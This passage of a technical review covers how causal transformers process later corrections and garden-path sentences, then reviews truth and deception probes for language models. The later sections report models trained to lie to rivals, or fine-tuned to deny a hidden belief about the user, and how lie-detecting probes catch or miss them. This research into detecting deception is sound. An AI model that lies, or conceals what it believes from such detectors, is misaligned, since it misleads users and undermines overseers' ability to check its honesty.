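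### Everything revised has to fit into later positions

The last position has to gather every fact the next prediction needs into a vector of fixed length. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways information can get lost in the process.

Researchers call one problem with causal transformers over-squashing, a term from work on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. At each layer of a causal transformer, information can stay at its current position or move to a later one. In "The bank was steep", a three-layer model has 10 routes from "The" to the final layer at the last position, 6 from "bank", 3 from "was" and only 1 from "steep" itself. The gap widens as the text gets longer and the model deeper.

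Barbero and colleagues turn this into a limit on how much the final vector yₙ can respond to a small change in the embedding vᵢ of token i. Slightly simplified, it is:

‖∂yₙ/∂vᵢ‖ ≤ C × (sum over all routes from i to n of the product of the weights along the route)

C is a constant. Each step's weight is its attention weight, rescaled to allow for normalisation. If the step stays in the same column, 1 is then added, because each layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it. A token with few routes, or with little attention along them, can have only a small effect on the final vector.

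A correction near the end of a prompt has fewer routes to the last position than the fact it corrects, but it can still influence that position more. The formula gives only an upper limit, and its derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although they depend on the text. A trained model can put a lot of weight on recent tokens, and Barbero and colleagues expect it to learn this because recent words usually matter most for predicting the next one.

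The other problem is representational collapse, where two different texts produce almost the same final vector. Suppose an attention head attends evenly to a 0 followed by ten 1s, and each token's value is its digit. The head outputs 10/11, about 0.909. With one more 1, it outputs 11/12, about 0.917. With 300 and 301 ones, the outputs are about 0.99668 and 0.99669, and bfloat16 rounds both to 0.99609, so the head gives the same output for both strings. Barbero and colleagues prove that the final vectors of a whole transformer also get arbitrarily close when two long texts differ only by a repeated last token, provided that the effect of position fades with distance.

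When Gemma 7B was asked to count the ones in a string, adding another one barely changed the final vector once the string had about 50 of them. The difference was close to the limit of the model's numerical precision. Vectors for strings of varied digits became similar more slowly, and in a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct. In a related test, Gemini 1.5 had to name the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero. It started answering "one" at around 300 digits, though it did much better when the zero came first. Both models date from 2024, so the exact lengths are weak evidence about current systems. Ordinary text is also far more varied than a string of ones.

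Lookbacks reduce how much information has to fit in the last position, because it can use a small pointer to fetch one drink or the contents of one box while everything else stays in its own column. This would also explain why Tang and colleagues could read the queried box at the end but not the others. Questions that depend on many updates are harder. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B answered 91% of the box questions correctly when one operation affected the box, and 57% when seven did. Over-squashing and mistakes with remove tags could both contribute to this drop.

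A later survey, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025), describes the shortage of routes from late tokens as a "runway problem", meaning that late tokens have less chance to refine and pass on their information. The term can mislead, because the last column goes through as many layers as any other. Late tokens lack later columns that could develop their information further. Lee uses the runway problem to explain why, in earlier work, pause tokens (blank tokens that a model learns to use as extra computing space) helped more at the end of a prompt than at the beginning, where they can't draw on anything in the prompt. The blank scratch tokens in Alur and colleagues' construction work on the same principle.

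Pause tokens require training, but a model that writes out its intermediate steps gets extra token positions to compute in without that training. When the task is to track what is in a box, the model can write down the contents after each operation, and later positions can read that line instead of working through the whole history. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is why step-by-step answers help with entity tracking. In CodeLlama-13B, the information at the box number about whether an object had been put in or removed became harder to read as the number of operations grew. Written steps shorten the stretch of text over which the model has to carry that information.

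## Ambiguous sentences that later words resolve

Garden-path sentences lead readers to one grammatical structure, which a later word then rules out. Most people who read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" first take the deer to be what the man hunted. When they reach "ran", they realize that "the deer" must be the subject of the main clause. These sentences are a clean test of revision because we can identify the word that overturns the first reading and the earlier words it affects.

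The hunting sentence is called an NP/Z sentence. The first verb seems to have a noun phrase (NP) as its object, but turns out to have none, or "zero" (Z). In the other common type, NP/S, the noun phrase turns out to begin an embedded sentence (S). Someone who reads "The guitarist knew the song was too long" may at first think that the guitarist knew the song, but the sentence means that he knew it was too long.

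In a causal model, the vectors at "the deer" are the same whether the sentence continues "ran into the woods" or "it ran into the woods", although the deer is the object only in the second case. A model can still interpret "ran" correctly if the vectors at "the deer" are compatible with both readings, or if later positions recompute the structure.

### Two readings in one vector

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for both in Pythia-70m (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2b (2.6 billion). They adapted 72 garden-path sentences, 24 of each of three types, and cut each off just before the word that settles its structure. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which he signed the bill, and "was" fits the reading in which "the bill" starts the main clause. For NP/S sentences,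 they used a full stop instead of the comma. The difference between the probabilities the model gives the two continuations roughly measures which reading it favours. They dropped the third type from the later analyses because the models gave little probability to either continuation.

Both models favoured the object reading in NP/Z sentences and the subject reading in NP/S sentences. To find out what drove these preferences, Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders. A single number in a model's vector often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the vector as a combination of many candidate directions, only a few of them in use at a time:

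f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the original vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, and the W's and b's are learned. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training pushes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is called a feature. Because a feature is usually zero, one can often tell what it stands for from the text that activates it. The autoencoders for Pythia had 32,768 features each.

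Hanna and Mueller estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the model's preference, and kept the features with a large effect. In Pythia this left 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S, which they labelled by hand. Most were word detectors in the lowest layers, such as one for "the". Some in the upper layers tracked grammar. One was active where a subordinate clause could end, another at the subjects of embedded clauses, and a third mostly at nouns that serve as objects.

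The researchers also changed the features to check whether their labels were right. In the NP/Z sentences they switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and moved the signal for the end of the clause from "bill" back to "signed". Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. The opposite changes reversed the model's ranking of the two continuations in NP/S sentences, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on a larger benchmark with almost 8,000 sentences of each type. The interventions also reversed the ranking in Gemma, though for NP/S both continuations became very unlikely, so some other word was probably more likely than either.

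With no intervention, the ambiguous fragments activated features for both readings. In Pythia, more than half of the features for each reading were active, with mean activations between 0.27 and 0.41. These features are zero on almost all text, so this is fairly good evidence that the model represents both structures at once.

Hanna and Mueller supported this with a type of probe that Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues developed in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022). These probes predict the grammatical relation between two words from their vectors. The probes assigned some probability to both readings, but they also did so for many sentences with only one possible reading, so this part of the evidence is weaker.

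If the vector at "bill" contains both readings, a later position can use the less likely one without any change to that vector. The experiments on fragments don't show whether this happens, because the fragments end before the disambiguating word.

### Repair and reanalysis

Hanna and Mueller gave the models whole sentences followed by questions. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", they asked whether the boy smiled (yes) and whether the boy fed the chicken (no, since someone fed it to him). Pythia gave the same answer to every question and scored 50%. Gemma correctly answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions (40 of 48) and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions (34 of 48), with two questions for each of 24 sentences.

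Two terms borrowed from research on human reading describe how a model might interpret these sentences correctly. In *repair*, positions at or after the disambiguating word use the subject and object features that the model computed earlier, perhaps selecting some and ignoring others. In *reanalysis*, those positions ignore the earlier grammatical features and start again from information that doesn't depend on how the sentence is interpreted, such as which words occurred. Both terms describe what later positions use. The earlier vectors stay the same, so "repair" here doesn't mean in-place revision.

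Gemma showed little sign of either repair or reanalysis. Hanna and Mueller compared the features that mattered for the fragments with those that mattered for the questions. Of all the features in either set, 0% were in both for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. Suppressing the features from the fragments usually changed the number of correct answers by at most one or two. The features that mattered most for the answers weren't grammatical. Many promoted "Yes" and were active on phrases such as "Of course". Hanna and Mueller consider this closer to reanalysis than to repair because the model doesn't reuse the old features, but it also lacks the new grammatical features that reanalysis in people would involve.

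That is a null result from an incomplete search, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out reanalysis. One can see how incomplete from a measure called faithfulness. It compares the preference m that the selected features (C) produce on their own with the preference of the full model (M), after subtracting what is left when every feature is zero (∅):

F = average of [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

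A set of features that fully accounted for the model's preference would score 1. Pythia's features scored 0.20 for NP/S and 3.48 for NP/Z. The NP/Z features produced more than three times the full model's preference, probably because the selection missed many features that pull the other way. Gemma's features scored 0.07 for NP/S and 0.23 for NP/Z. Getting close to 1 would take hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. When two feature sets each leave out most of the mechanism, a lack of overlap between them is weak evidence about the parts left out. The features for both readings are better established, because the interventions changed the output as predicted.

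Larger models also get such questions wrong. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested models from several families. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%, followed by Gemma-2-27B at 74%. People averaged 37% on questions about the misreading, but they saw the sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to answer, whereas the models were given the whole text and a few worked examples.

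Stale vectors explain at most part of the models' errors. Models did worse when the wrong answer was plausible (a man hunting a deer is more plausible than a man hunting a child), even for sentences with no misleading opening, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". The scoring is also strict, because it counts "yes" as the wrong answer to whether the man hunted the deer, although the sentence leaves open what he hunted.

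Models that reason in writing before answering have more positions in which to re-encode the sentence. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote slightly longer reasoning for garden-path sentences than for versions with the clauses swapped. Longer reasoning alone doesn't show that the model was correcting a misreading. Amouyal and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

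### Later text still uses the abandoned reading

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026), a preprint covering 24 open models from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, provides the most direct evidence on larger models. Ding gave each model a garden-path sentence and then measured its predictions for a new sentence with different content words, such as "While the nurse washed the baby", rather than asking it questions. People who have just read a garden-path sentence tend to reuse the structure they had to give up. A model that does the same should be more likely to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed".

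Ding measured this inclination by comparing the probability of "While the nurse washed the baby," with that of "While the nurse washed, the baby", which has the same words but puts the comma before the noun. A garden-path sentence could affect this comparison simply because it lacks a comma, or because of its verb. Ding therefore used four openings for the first sentence, each followed by "the deer ran into the woods":

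| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| **Verb that can take an object** | While the man hunted | While the man hunted, |
| **Verb that cannot** | While the man slept | While the man slept, |

Only the top-left version misleads the reader. Subtracting the bottom row from the top row in each column, and then the right-hand result from the left-hand one, isolates the effect of the abandoned reading, which Ding calls the residue. It averaged 0.72 in natural-log units across 22 models, which roughly doubles the odds of treating the noun as an object. When the deer really was the object of the first sentence, the effect was only about a third larger. The residue was positive in all 22 models and clearly above zero in 21. When 12 of the models wrote their own continuations, the abandoned reading also raised the share of sentences with an object by an average of 5 percentage points.

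About two thirds of the residue remained when Ding used "While the man hunted they ran into the woods" as the comparison. That sentence also lacks a comma, but "they" can't be an object, so a learned tendency to leave commas out doesn't fully explain the residue.

Activation patching showed where the later text picks this up. Ding took the vectors at "the deer" from the version with a comma, where the model already treats the deer as a subject, put them into the garden-path run at every layer, and recomputed the rest of the sentence. The new sentence could then attend to the altered keys and values at "the deer" alone, or at "ran into the woods" alone, with the originals everywhere else. The table gives the share of the residue that was left:

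| Positions with altered keys and values | Nine models, pooled | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the deer" | 37% | 1% | 1% |
| "ran into the woods" | 101% | 194% | 189% |

In the two largest models, nearly all of the residue came from vectors the model had computed before reaching "ran", although the uncertainty is considerable and up to about a fifth of the residue could have remained after those vectors were swapped. The result was less clear in some smaller models, and Qwen3-8B-Base kept 71% of the residue. Most of the residue also remained when the vectors for "the deer" were replaced with ones from another run in which the model took it as an object, so the effect depends on the reading that the vectors encode and not on the swap itself.

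After models read one garden-path sentence, their surprisal on the next one fell, and it fell further when their surprisal on the first had been higher. The vectors at "ran into the woods" carry some of this adaptation, since replacing them weakened it in all nine models. The adaptation counteracts the residue, which probably explains why the residue nearly doubled in the largest models after the replacement.

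The model's context therefore contains an old vector with the abandoned reading and newer vectors that reflect the corrected one, and the model uses both when processing later text. This is strong evidence that, at least for this kind of sentence, re-encoding leaves the old representation both unchanged and active. The patching covers nine open models and English sentences of the NP/Z type. Ding chose the four-way comparison after seeing results from the first two models, but it then held up on sentences set aside to test it.

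These results also fit with Hanna and Mueller's, because answering a question about a sentence and continuing the text after it seem to draw on different information. Gemma barely used the earlier grammatical features to answer questions, while Ding's models clearly used earlier vectors to predict new text. Ding measured both behaviours in the same models and found that the sentences with the largest residue were not the ones that produced the most wrong answers.

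Ding ran a similar test on plain corrections, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model then had to complete "To confirm, the meeting is on". To control for the mention of Thursday, Ding compared this with a text in which Thursday was the day of a dinner. In eight of nine models, the odds of the withdrawn day relative to the correct one were about 2 to 10 times higher after the correction than in the dinner text. The models could still have answered with the correct day despite this increase.

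The old statement affected the answer by different routes in different models. In six models, the effect was just as strong when Ding blocked the answer's attention to the old statement. It disappeared only when Ding stopped all later positions from attending to that statement, so the withdrawn day had reached the answer through those positions, among them the words of the correction. The answer drew on the old statement directly in the other three models, which were Llama-3.1-70B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Ding had not predicted this split, and all 200 test texts came from ten templates, so the difference between models may not generalise.

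### Rerunning an encoder after every word

For comparison, Madureira and colleagues studied models that can change the earlier vectors. These models use restart-incremental processing, the method described earlier, which reruns a bidirectional encoder such as BERT from scratch after each added word.

They used 24 NP/S sentences and 24 of the type that Hanna and Mueller had dropped, such as "The dancer assigned the ballet achieved incredible success". Here "assigned" looks like the main verb until "achieved" shows that it means "who was assigned". They also used 281 compounds like "public service", where the second noun changes the role of the first.

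Even in control sentences, the next word moved a word's last-layer vector in BERT by an average cosine distance of 0.34 to 0.39. By the fourth further word, the average shift fell to 0.04 or 0.05 in the controls for the two garden-path types. In the garden-path sentences, the second disambiguating word ("incredible" in the example) appears at this position. It moved the first verb's vector by 0.15 in NP/S sentences and 0.14 in the other type, about three times the shift in the controls. In the compounds, the second noun moved the first noun's vector by about 0.41, compared with 0.34 for a comma in the same place.

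The direction of the change supports the idea that BERT was correcting a misreading. At each step in the NP/S sentences, Madureira and colleagues measured how far the first verb's vector was from its final version. They did the same for sentences in which "that" prevents the misreading ("The professor noticed that the grant gained more attention"). While the model was processing "the grant", the verb's vector was further from its final version in the misleading sentences. One word after "gained", the difference had almost disappeared. Most of the change was at "noticed" rather than at "grant", so looking only at the ambiguous noun would have missed most of it.

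They also ran two parsers, built on bidirectional encoders, that label the grammatical links between words. In the ambiguous sentences, large shifts in the parsers' internal attention correlated with changes in the links they assigned, at between 0.79 and 0.99, so in these systems in-place revision does accompany a changed answer.

The encoders were trained on full sentences, so feeding them fragments may cause some of the change in their representations. Every ambiguity was resolved within three or four words, and the size of the effect varied widely between sentences.

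Madureira and colleagues ran GPT-2 and OPT, two causal models, for contrast. They measured how far the vectors in an ambiguous sentence were from those in the version with "that", and subtracted the distance for a similar pair with an unambiguous verb such as "said". The middle layers of GPT-2 showed a difference, which they interpret as the change the model would make if it could revise. The difference was close to zero at GPT-2's last layer, but some of it remained at OPT's. This method compares sentences with two different openings, rather than one vector before and after the later verb. It therefore shows how an earlier cue would have changed the representation of the noun phrase, a change the later verb can't make.

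### The target word and the last word

Word meanings raise the same issue as sentence structure. If "bank" comes before the words that settle its sense, that sense may be easier to read from the representation of the sentence's last word than from that of "bank". Jin (2026), in *RSD*, made an exploratory comparison of this kind in GPT-2 using Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, labeled by whether the word has the same sense in both.

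For each word, Jin fitted a triangle to the vectors of all its occurrences and described each occurrence by three weights, one per corner, that add up to one. If the vectors encode the sense, pairs with the same sense should have more similar weights than pairs with different senses. The scores below give the probability that this holds for a randomly chosen pair of each kind, so 0.5 is chance:

| Word | Same-sense pairs | At the word itself | At the last word |
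|---|---|---|---|
| drive | 3 of 27 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| stay | 6 of 23 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| make | 25 of 40 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| break | 16 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| cover | 4 of 28 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| give | 10 of 40 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| play | 24 of 40 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

"Drive" and "stay" followed the expected pattern, with a weak signal of the word's sense at the word itself and a stronger one at the end of the sentence. For "give", the signal was stronger at the word than at the end. Its sense may often be clear from the words before it, while the last position also has to represent the rest of the sentence and predict what comes next. The signal for "play" was weak in both places, which could mean either that GPT-2 doesn't separate its senses or that a triangle is too simple to show the separation.

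The data are too limited to support a stronger conclusion. The result for "drive" rests on three same-sense pairs, and each score comes from the best-performing layer, which biases both columns upward. Jin calls the improvements for "drive" and "stay" exploratory, and did not compare the method with a standard probe or with plain cosine distance. A better test would vary only the words after the target. The vector at the target would then be identical in every version, so any difference in sense that a probe found at the last word would have to come from the later context.

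## How probes read truth and deception from token representations

Researchers also use probes to look for truth and lying in a model's internal states. As with word senses, it matters which token the probe reads. If a text makes a claim and then withdraws it, only a probe on the later tokens can respond to the withdrawal.

### Finding a truth direction

To build a truth probe, researchers collect simple statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They run the model on each statement and save the vector at one layer and one token position. Then they look for a truth direction, a line along which the vectors for true and false statements separate. They usually pick the layer where the separation is clearest.

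The simplest method subtracts the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new statement with vector x gets the score θ·x, which the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) can turn into a probability. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls this a mass-mean probe.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two true statements have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 3), and two false ones have (−1, −1) and (−1, −3). The averages are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their difference is θ = (2, 4). A new statement with the vector (0.5, 0.5) scores 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 that it is true.

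Logistic regression learns a weight vector w and an offset b:

p(true) = σ(w·x + b)

Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the correct labels. On the four points above, with no penalty on large weights, it converges to the direction (1, 1), because that leaves the widest gap between the groups. Marks and Tegmark argue that the resulting probe can classify well even if its direction is a poor guide to how the model represents truth. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the probe's direction away from that feature.

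Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced it a year before the mass-mean probe. They wrote each yes-no question out twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No", and saved the vector at the last token of each version. They then subtracted the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" vector from all the "No" versions, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives the two versions, CCS minimises this quantity, averaged over all questions:

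[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the method separates the statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and reported the better one.

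Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after correction for a bias towards one label, and logistic regression trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. The averages exclude a sixth model, which had trained on most of the datasets. CCS was 61.7% accurate on GPT-J, the only causal decoder of the six. The other five contain bidirectional encoders, so these results provide little evidence about causal models in particular.

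CCS can also find the wrong feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference between the versions need not be what the model knows.

### Why "not" can reverse the direction

A direction that correctly classifies "The city of Toronto is in Canada" may fail on "The city of Toronto is not in Canada". One possible reason is that the probe has learned to detect association instead of truth. "Toronto" and "Canada" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe may also detect how probable a statement is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability Llama-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements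 about where cities are and −0.63 for the negated versions, since the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, separate the two effects by fitting two directions at once. They approximate the vector of a statement on topic i as:

x ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μᵢ is the average vector for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the polarity, +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

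In the two-number example, let μᵢ be zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). Plain true statements then average (1, 2), as before, and negated true statements average (1, −2). The table compares the direction found from plain statements with the one found from both kinds:

| Statement | Average vector | Score with θ = (2, 4), plain only | Score with θ = (2, 0), both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
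| Plain, false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe classifies all the affirmative statements correctly but misclassifies all the negated ones. If t_P were weaker, it would misclassify only some of the negated statements.

In Llama-3-8B, true and false statements of both kinds separated along t_G with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from t_G and a separate direction for polarity. It was 93.9% accurate on topics it had not trained on, about the same as logistic regression (94.6%). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on both kinds of statement.

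The gap was larger on lies that the model told in role-play. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who tells a buyer that a house has no bug problem. This is a lie in the version where the prompt mentions termites, and honest in the other. On 104 clear-cut replies, the new classifier was 93.8% accurate, compared with 90.5% for difference of means and 79% for logistic regression. The probe reads the last token of the reply, which in the termite version can draw on both the agent's denial and the fact in the prompt that contradicts it.

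### What patching and steering add

An accurate probe shows that a position contains information correlated with truth, but not that the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark used two methods to test whether it does.

They first used activation patching to find which token positions affect the model's true-or-false answer. The prompt gave two labelled examples, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced one vector at a time with the corresponding vector from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far Llama-2-13B moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Three groups of positions mattered: the city's name, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the end of the whole prompt. The first group probably identifies the city, and the last already contains the answer. They concluded that the middle group represents whether the statement is true, and put their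 probes there. They chose the full stop over the last word because vectors at the last word sometimes clustered by word, so that all the statements ending in "China" were grouped together.

They then steered the model by adding the truth direction to the vectors in this middle group when the statement was false, and subtracting it when the statement was true. A score of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements as confidently as it normally treats true ones, or true statements as it normally treats false ones. In Llama-2-13B, with probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish vocabulary, difference of means scored 0.85 for false to true and 0.97 for true to false. Logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two methods classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. Their scores were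 much closer in the 70-billion-parameter model.

Successful steering shows that a direction affects the model's answer, but the direction may represent something that only overlaps with truth. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from text with no factual content, using only the difference between likely and unlikely final words. This direction was a poor truth classifier overall, yet steering Llama-2-13B with it scored 0.70 and 0.54. True vocabulary statements are also more probable, so pushing the model towards probable text may have been enough.

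### True, believed and meant to deceive

Suppose a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The statement is false regardless of what the model believes. The model may have made a mistake, or it may believe the statement is false, by which researchers usually mean that it reliably answers "Canberra" in a neutral setting. Even if it believes the statement is false, it may not intend to mislead the reader, because its instructions may require the statement. A model can also mislead someone using only true statements.

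Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial facts for their truth datasets. The models almost certainly know these facts, so a statement's truth and the model's view of it nearly always agree. A probe trained on these datasets could be tracking either one or, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, what people commonly believe.

In the same way, a probe can track the answer the model is supposed to give instead of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should tell it to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish them.

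Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. It ranked nearly every pair backwards, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for the true value. The truth was therefore still perfectly readable at the same position, although the first result could easily look as if the model had learned to hide it. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the secret value outright, so these probes may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

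### Where the probe reads

The texts "The bank is closed today. That was a lie." and "The bank is closed today. That was a fact." share their first nine tokens, counting the first full stop. A probe on any of these tokens must give the same score in both texts, apart from rounding. Scores can differ only at "lie" or "fact" and at the final full stop.

Many probes average their scores over several tokens, which mixes the two kinds of position. Suppose that a probe gives each of the six tokens in the claim a score of 2, where higher means "true", and gives "That", "was" and "a" a score of 1 each. It gives "lie" and its full stop −4 each, and "fact" and its full stop 2 each. These numbers are invented, but the pattern of what can and can't change follows from the causal mask:

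| What the probe reads | "That was a lie." | "That was a fact." |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the claim | 2 | 2 |
| Final full stop | −4 | 2 |
| Average over all 11 tokens | 0.64 | 1.73 |
| Average over all tokens, if the claim has 60 | 1.77 | 1.95 |

The average falls from 1.73 to 0.64 although no score within the claim has changed. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the model had revised its representation of the claim. In the last row, the correction is just as clear at the final full stop but barely affects the average, so a low threshold on the average could miss it.

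A probe's score also depends on which tokens it averages over. Some deception probes average only over the assistant's message, so a later user reply such as "That was a lie" cannot change that message's score.

A probe's score at the final full stop is also hard to interpret, because "That was a lie" is itself a statement. If the bank is open, the claim is false and the sentence calling it a lie is true. A probe trained to read a statement's truth at its full stop might then give a high score, while one that responds to words like "lie" might give a low one. Neither score would directly measure whether the claim is true.

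Restating a claim after a correction lets a probe test whether the correction affects how the model represents the claim. In "The bank is closed today. That was a lie. The bank is closed today.", the second copy of the claim comes after the correction. One can compare the probe's score at the final full stop with its score in a version that says "That was a fact" instead. Any difference must come from that change in wording, and would show that the model encoded the restated claim in light of the correction. If there is no difference, the model may not have carried the correction over, or may have stored it in a direction that the probe doesn't read.

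Even when a probe always reads from the same position, the meaning of what it reads can change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) always read from the "Yes" or "No" that answers a question, and found that the factuality direction there can reverse depending on the conversation before it.

Which token position to probe depends on the question. The claim's own tokens are a reasonable place to check whether a model represented a claim as false when it generated it, because they can reflect all the text up to that point and nothing after it. Checking whether the claim still holds given the whole text requires probing a later position.

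### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built one of the best-known deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They gave a model the same kind of factual sentences with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and trained logistic regression to tell the two conditions apart from the vectors at a single layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that they trained on every token of the response except the last five, presumably to keep the probe from relying on how the sentence ends. To score a message, they average the probe's scores over its tokens.

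The probe achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in the original tests. In a role-playing test, it caught at least 96% of the lies at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of honest responses. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% figure only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens in ordinary responses, although the probe judges a response by its average token score. When they set the threshold from each response's average instead, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

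*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests lie detectors on a wider range of cases. Some of its models lie because a prompt tells them to, and others lie because of fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model, for example, acts as if the user has a particular gender but denies knowing it. According to Cooney and colleagues, this kind of probe and a detector based on the model's output probabilities both performed close to chance in many of these settings.

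It is hard to tell how much of that is due to the detectors. A model that has learned to deny something may have no internal record that the denial is false, in which case there is no lie to detect. The labels are also noisy. In one part of the benchmark, a model counts as lying if it gets a question about dangerous knowledge wrong under pressure after getting it right in harmless settings. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the supposedly correct answers, it disagreed with 34% of them in examples labelled as lies and 13% in examples labelled honest.

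Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained their own models on hidden behaviours that show up in the written reasoning before each answer. In one case the reasoning notes that the user is female, and the reply then denies knowing the user's gender. They compared detectors on these models and on models that lied because of a prompt. The scores are median balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance:

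| Detector | Lies from a prompt | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the message, after Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The first probe failed partly because its threshold was in the wrong place. Its AUROC on the trained lies was 0.75, the same as the second probe's, so it ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. Another model that read the written reasoning scored higher than either probe, at 0.82, but the comparison is unfair because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning mentions the hidden belief.

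### Asking a question after the answer

The second probe in the table reads a new representation, at a position that didn't exist when the model gave its original answer. Cooney and colleagues append a question such as "Did you lie in the last message?", let the model answer yes or no, and train the probe on the vector at that word. That vector can carry information from the whole exchange, including anything after the claim. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a related version that appends "Was your last response deceptive?" and always fills in "No", so the probe reads the same word every time.

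Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) extend this approach in *Telling FIBS* with a dataset of 163,016 conversations. They built about three quarters of these by adding a follow-up question to existing material. The answer to the follow-up can be honest or dishonest, regardless of whether the first answer was honest. The label depends only on the final answer, so a model that lied and then admits it counts as honest. These labels train the probe to judge the last statement rather than whether the conversation contains a lie, which removes the ambiguity of "That was a lie."

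To check an earlier response, they append "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the model twice, once with "Yes." filled in as the reply and once with "No.". They subtract the second score from the first:

contrast = f("Yes.") − f("No.")

Here f is the probe's score for a falsehood, and the contrast is the score for "Yes." minus the score for "No." If the response was a lie, "Yes." is false and "No." is true. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would give a contrast of 0.6. After an honest response, the scores might be 0.2 and 0.7, for a contrast of −0.5. Subtracting cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally. The probes read only the last user message and the reply to it, so once the question is added, they read none of the original response's tokens.

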